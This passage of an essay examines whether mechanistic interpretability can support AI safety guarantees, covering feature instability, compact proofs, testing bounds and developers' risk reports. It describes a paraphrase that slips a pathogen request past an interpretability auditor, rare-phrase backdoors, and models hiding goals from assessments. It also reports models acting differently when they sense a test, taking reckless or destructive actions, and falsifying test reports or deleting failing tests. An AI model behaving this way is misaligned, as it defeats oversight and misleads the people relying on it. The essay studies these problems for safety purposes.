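However, the explainer's choices can be part of what a claim means without affecting whether it is true. "C is the mechanism for false reports" may well depend on a perspective. But anyone with the weights and the prompts can check a claim that specifies a question, a range of inputs and an intervention, such as "On these 5,000 prompts, setting these 12 heads to their average outputs reduces false reports from 8% to below 1%." In the same way, a committee chooses the boundaries of an electoral district, but whether more than half of its residents voted is a matter of fact.

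Perspectivalism does draw attention to a different problem: the developer may choose which true claim to make. Miller and colleagues and Mahale found that results can depend heavily on the settings, so a developer who picks the settings after seeing the results can report something accurate but misleading. Realists have this problem too, because they also let the developer choose the phenomenon. A regulator could fix the settings in advance or require results for all defensible settings, and neither remedy assumes that there is one true boundary.

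The claim about 12 heads and 5,000 prompts is easy to check because it is narrow, but people who use the assistant want to know about their own prompts. Someone has to argue separately that those prompts are similar to the 5,000.

### A real boundary that the tools miss

Realists can promise a developer that there is a fact about what the model is doing, but not that anyone will find it. For large models, researchers often interpret a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder for the activations or a transcoder for an MLP block. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how well these interpretations hold when a prompt is reworded. In their example, an auditor sees features related to cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. After a slight paraphrase, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

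They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after such changes in five families of models. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 for GPT-2's autoencoder and between 0.37 and 0.70 for the other stand-ins. (At 0.27, the two lists share eight or nine of their 20 features.) When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.05, or about two shared features.

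Some of this instability may belong to the models. The underlying model changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-word replacements, so its internal computation may really have changed. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the stand-in can differ from the model. For an autoencoder, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \leq \delta \quad \text{for every activation } h \text{ in a region } \mathcal{H},$$

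where $\mathcal{H}$ surrounds the activations for the original sentence, and the double bars stand for the largest error in any coordinate. In GPT-2, the possible error grew in later layers until, in their view, meaningful interpretation was arguably no longer possible. Retraining the autoencoder with the whole region in mind reduced the provable error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every change in the region. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of prompts through a whole language model, so these results treat each layer separately.

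How much a developer can learn from finding nothing depends on how often the tool would have found something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and a tool detects such mechanisms 90% of the time with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

If the tool detects only 30% of such mechanisms, the chance is still about 7.2%. A realist can use this reasoning, but only with an estimate of the detection rate. Realism doesn't provide that estimate, though researchers might get one by testing the tool on models in which they have deliberately planted a mechanism.

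### How an explanation can shorten a proof

Some guarantees use an explanation without depending on its truth. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every input would prove one, but the proof would be extremely long. A researcher who understands how the model works should be able to skip most of the inputs.

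They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

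To see how this helps, take the input 5, 20, 60, 12. The model gives its answer at the last position, so the final 12 has a special role. Ignoring the order of the other numbers, let $s_n$ be the support that the number $n$ gives to the right answer, 60, over some wrong answer, weighted by how strongly the head attends to $n$. The model prefers 60 if the total is positive, and the total can be rewritten:

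$$s_5 + s_{20} + s_{60} + s_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2s_5 + s_{60} + s_{12}) + (2s_{20} + s_{60} + s_{12})\big].$$

The two expressions in round brackets are the totals for the inputs 5, 5, 60, 12 and 20, 20, 60, 12. If the model gets both right, both totals are positive, so it must also get 5, 20, 60, 12 right. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The work then grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, which is why the proof is called "cubic".

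Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies. The shortest ones use more of the explanation, for example by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. The table gives averages over the 151 models. Its last column gives roughly how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation behind the proof is right.

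| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every input** | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| **Cubic** | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| **Shorter than cubic** | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| **The same, with cruder handling of errors** | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The bounds fall because a proof has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Analysts don't have to choose between zero, mean and resampling ablation, because pessimal ablation allows for the most damaging values.

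*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid "regardless of the given interpretation", so a bad explanation makes it weak but not false. Realists and every kind of perspectivalist can therefore rely on the bound, whether or not the explanation describes the one true mechanism.

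Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Two earlier teams had published rival explanations of networks like these, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a new one that includes parts of both. They used it to prove that 45% of their networks are at least 95% accurate, and this was three times faster than checking every input. They could not get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone.

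This gives realists some encouragement, because better explanations tend to give better bounds. When Gross and colleagues used proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, the bounds were tighter for models that came closer to working that way. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. But two different explanations could get the same grade, and a developer who only wants the guarantee could then use either.

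### Why compact proofs haven't reached large models

Small errors compound when a proof has to assume the worst at every step. Gross and colleagues could safely approximate the matrix that determines where the head attends. But when they approximated each of the matrices that make it up and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

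*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) runs into the same difficulty while trying to automate the procedure. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses one list of features for many layers at once. If the features reproduce the activations of layer $l-1$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error at the next layer satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

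where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error it adds. If $K_l$ were 2 at each of 12 layers, the proof would have to allow for the first error growing 4,096 times, even if it never grows in practice. The researchers obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers of a small story-writing model but not for the whole model.

Part of $\tau_l$ arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. The researchers reduced this part by penalising it while training the crosscoder. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the MLP's performance, compared with 10% without it. So it may be possible to choose features that make proofs easier, whether or not they best describe the network for other purposes.

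Even a perfect method would need a precise statement of what to prove, and a false report is much harder to define than the largest of four numbers. A bound on average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model never fails. If a proof guarantees 95.31% accuracy on 16.8 million inputs, the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of them.

### What testing alone can guarantee

A developer can get a guarantee of a different kind with no explanation at all. If a model fails each independent test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

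$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 300 failures per million prompts, and calculating this limit doesn't require knowing where any circuit ends.

For the networks that pick the largest number, testing gives a tighter bound on the error rate than the cubic proof does. A model with 99.92% accuracy would get about 8 of 10,000 random inputs wrong, which would put its error rate below about 0.14% with 95% confidence. The cubic proof guarantees only that the error rate is below 4.7%.

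But the bound from testing applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one prompt in ten million triggers a backdoor. A test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, but someone who knows it can use it every time. A proof like the cubic one is more useful here because it identifies particular inputs on which the model can't go wrong, no matter who chooses them.

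It may also be possible to estimate the probability of rare failures from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer instead of running examples. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. So far it works on networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a simple, known distribution. Because it only gives estimates, it can't show that a failure is impossible.

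### What developers and regulators do with interpretability

Developers mostly use interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's recent documents resemble safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The evaluation organisation METR independently reviewed the report.

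The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 argues in three steps that the model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. First, models trained in the usual way are unlikely to have such goals. Second, an assessment that included simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring and external testing found no evidence of them. Third, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. This last step corresponds to the detection rate in the calculation above, since a lack of evidence is reassuring only if the assessment had a good chance of detecting such goals. Anthropic says that no step is enough alone, and describes the white-box work on its recent models, which examines their internals, as "limited".

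Later documents also make graded claims. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but its limitations include forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find than expected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the tests done before release, describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Neither judgement is a proof that no dangerous mechanism exists.

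Much of the interpretability work behind these judgements doesn't use circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. The method doesn't require a circuit boundary, because each description describes what an activation represents, not which parts of the network produced it.

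Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. If this is right, the model isn't simply failing to recognise the problem, but the finding doesn't yet show what part that awareness plays in the action.

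The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 tries to make that connection. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools link an internal state to a concrete choice the model makes. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the scores indicate only that awareness contributed to a choice, and leave out the direction and size of the effect. A developer therefore still doesn't know how much worse the model would behave if it were unaware of the test. Suppressing the relevant representations and comparing the results would help answer that.

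As Mahale notes, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply technical documentation that describes the system's "general logic" and assesses the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. People affected by certain automated decisions also have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. None of these provisions specifically requires a circuit. Mahale thinks circuits are an obvious source of evidence for such explanations, but that filing one is worthwhile only if a second analyst would file something compatible. A perspectivalist could partly address this concern by requiring analysts to file their settings along with their conclusions, so that a second analyst could at least check the same claim.

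### How much understanding does safety need?

The AI Act also requires human overseers of high-risk systems to understand their capacities and limitations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that this takes knowledge of how the whole system is organised. Methods that explain single decisions don't show how a system will behave in new situations, and testing can't cover every input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, but researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both pictures of objects and written words. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport weapons scanner had the same weakness.

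The example supports a weaker conclusion than Kästner and Crook's. Researchers could explain the mistake once they understood one group of neurons, without understanding the rest of CLIP. They would need to know much more to be sure that CLIP had no other weakness of this kind, and would again face the problem of surveying all its mechanisms. Kästner and Crook's position also doesn't depend on realism. They define a system's opacity relative to a person's knowledge and interests, and Kästner has argued elsewhere that levels of mechanisms reflect researchers' perspectives. Evidently someone can hold such views and still expect mechanistic explanations to make systems safer.

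Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for understanding this complete. Neel Nanda favours a pragmatic approach, in which researchers work on real models and judge their progress by empirical results, even if they only partly understand the models. This approach suits claims that a circuit contributes to a behaviour, and directly testable claims about disabling a circuit. If changing some heads reliably reduces false reports on realistic prompts, the change is useful even if those heads are not the whole mechanism. But a partial understanding may no longer hold when the prompts or the model change.

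Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects this deeper understanding to carry over better from one model to the next. Such a circuit would support the claims about both sufficiency and disabling, so on the prompts tested, no backup mechanism would keep producing the behaviour once the circuit was disabled. A realist will find this goal natural, but a perspectivalist can share it, since both properties are facts once someone has fixed the behaviour, the prompts and the ablation. However, a necessary and sufficient circuit for false test reports would not show whether the same assistant also has a mechanism for some other behaviour, such as deleting the tests that fail.
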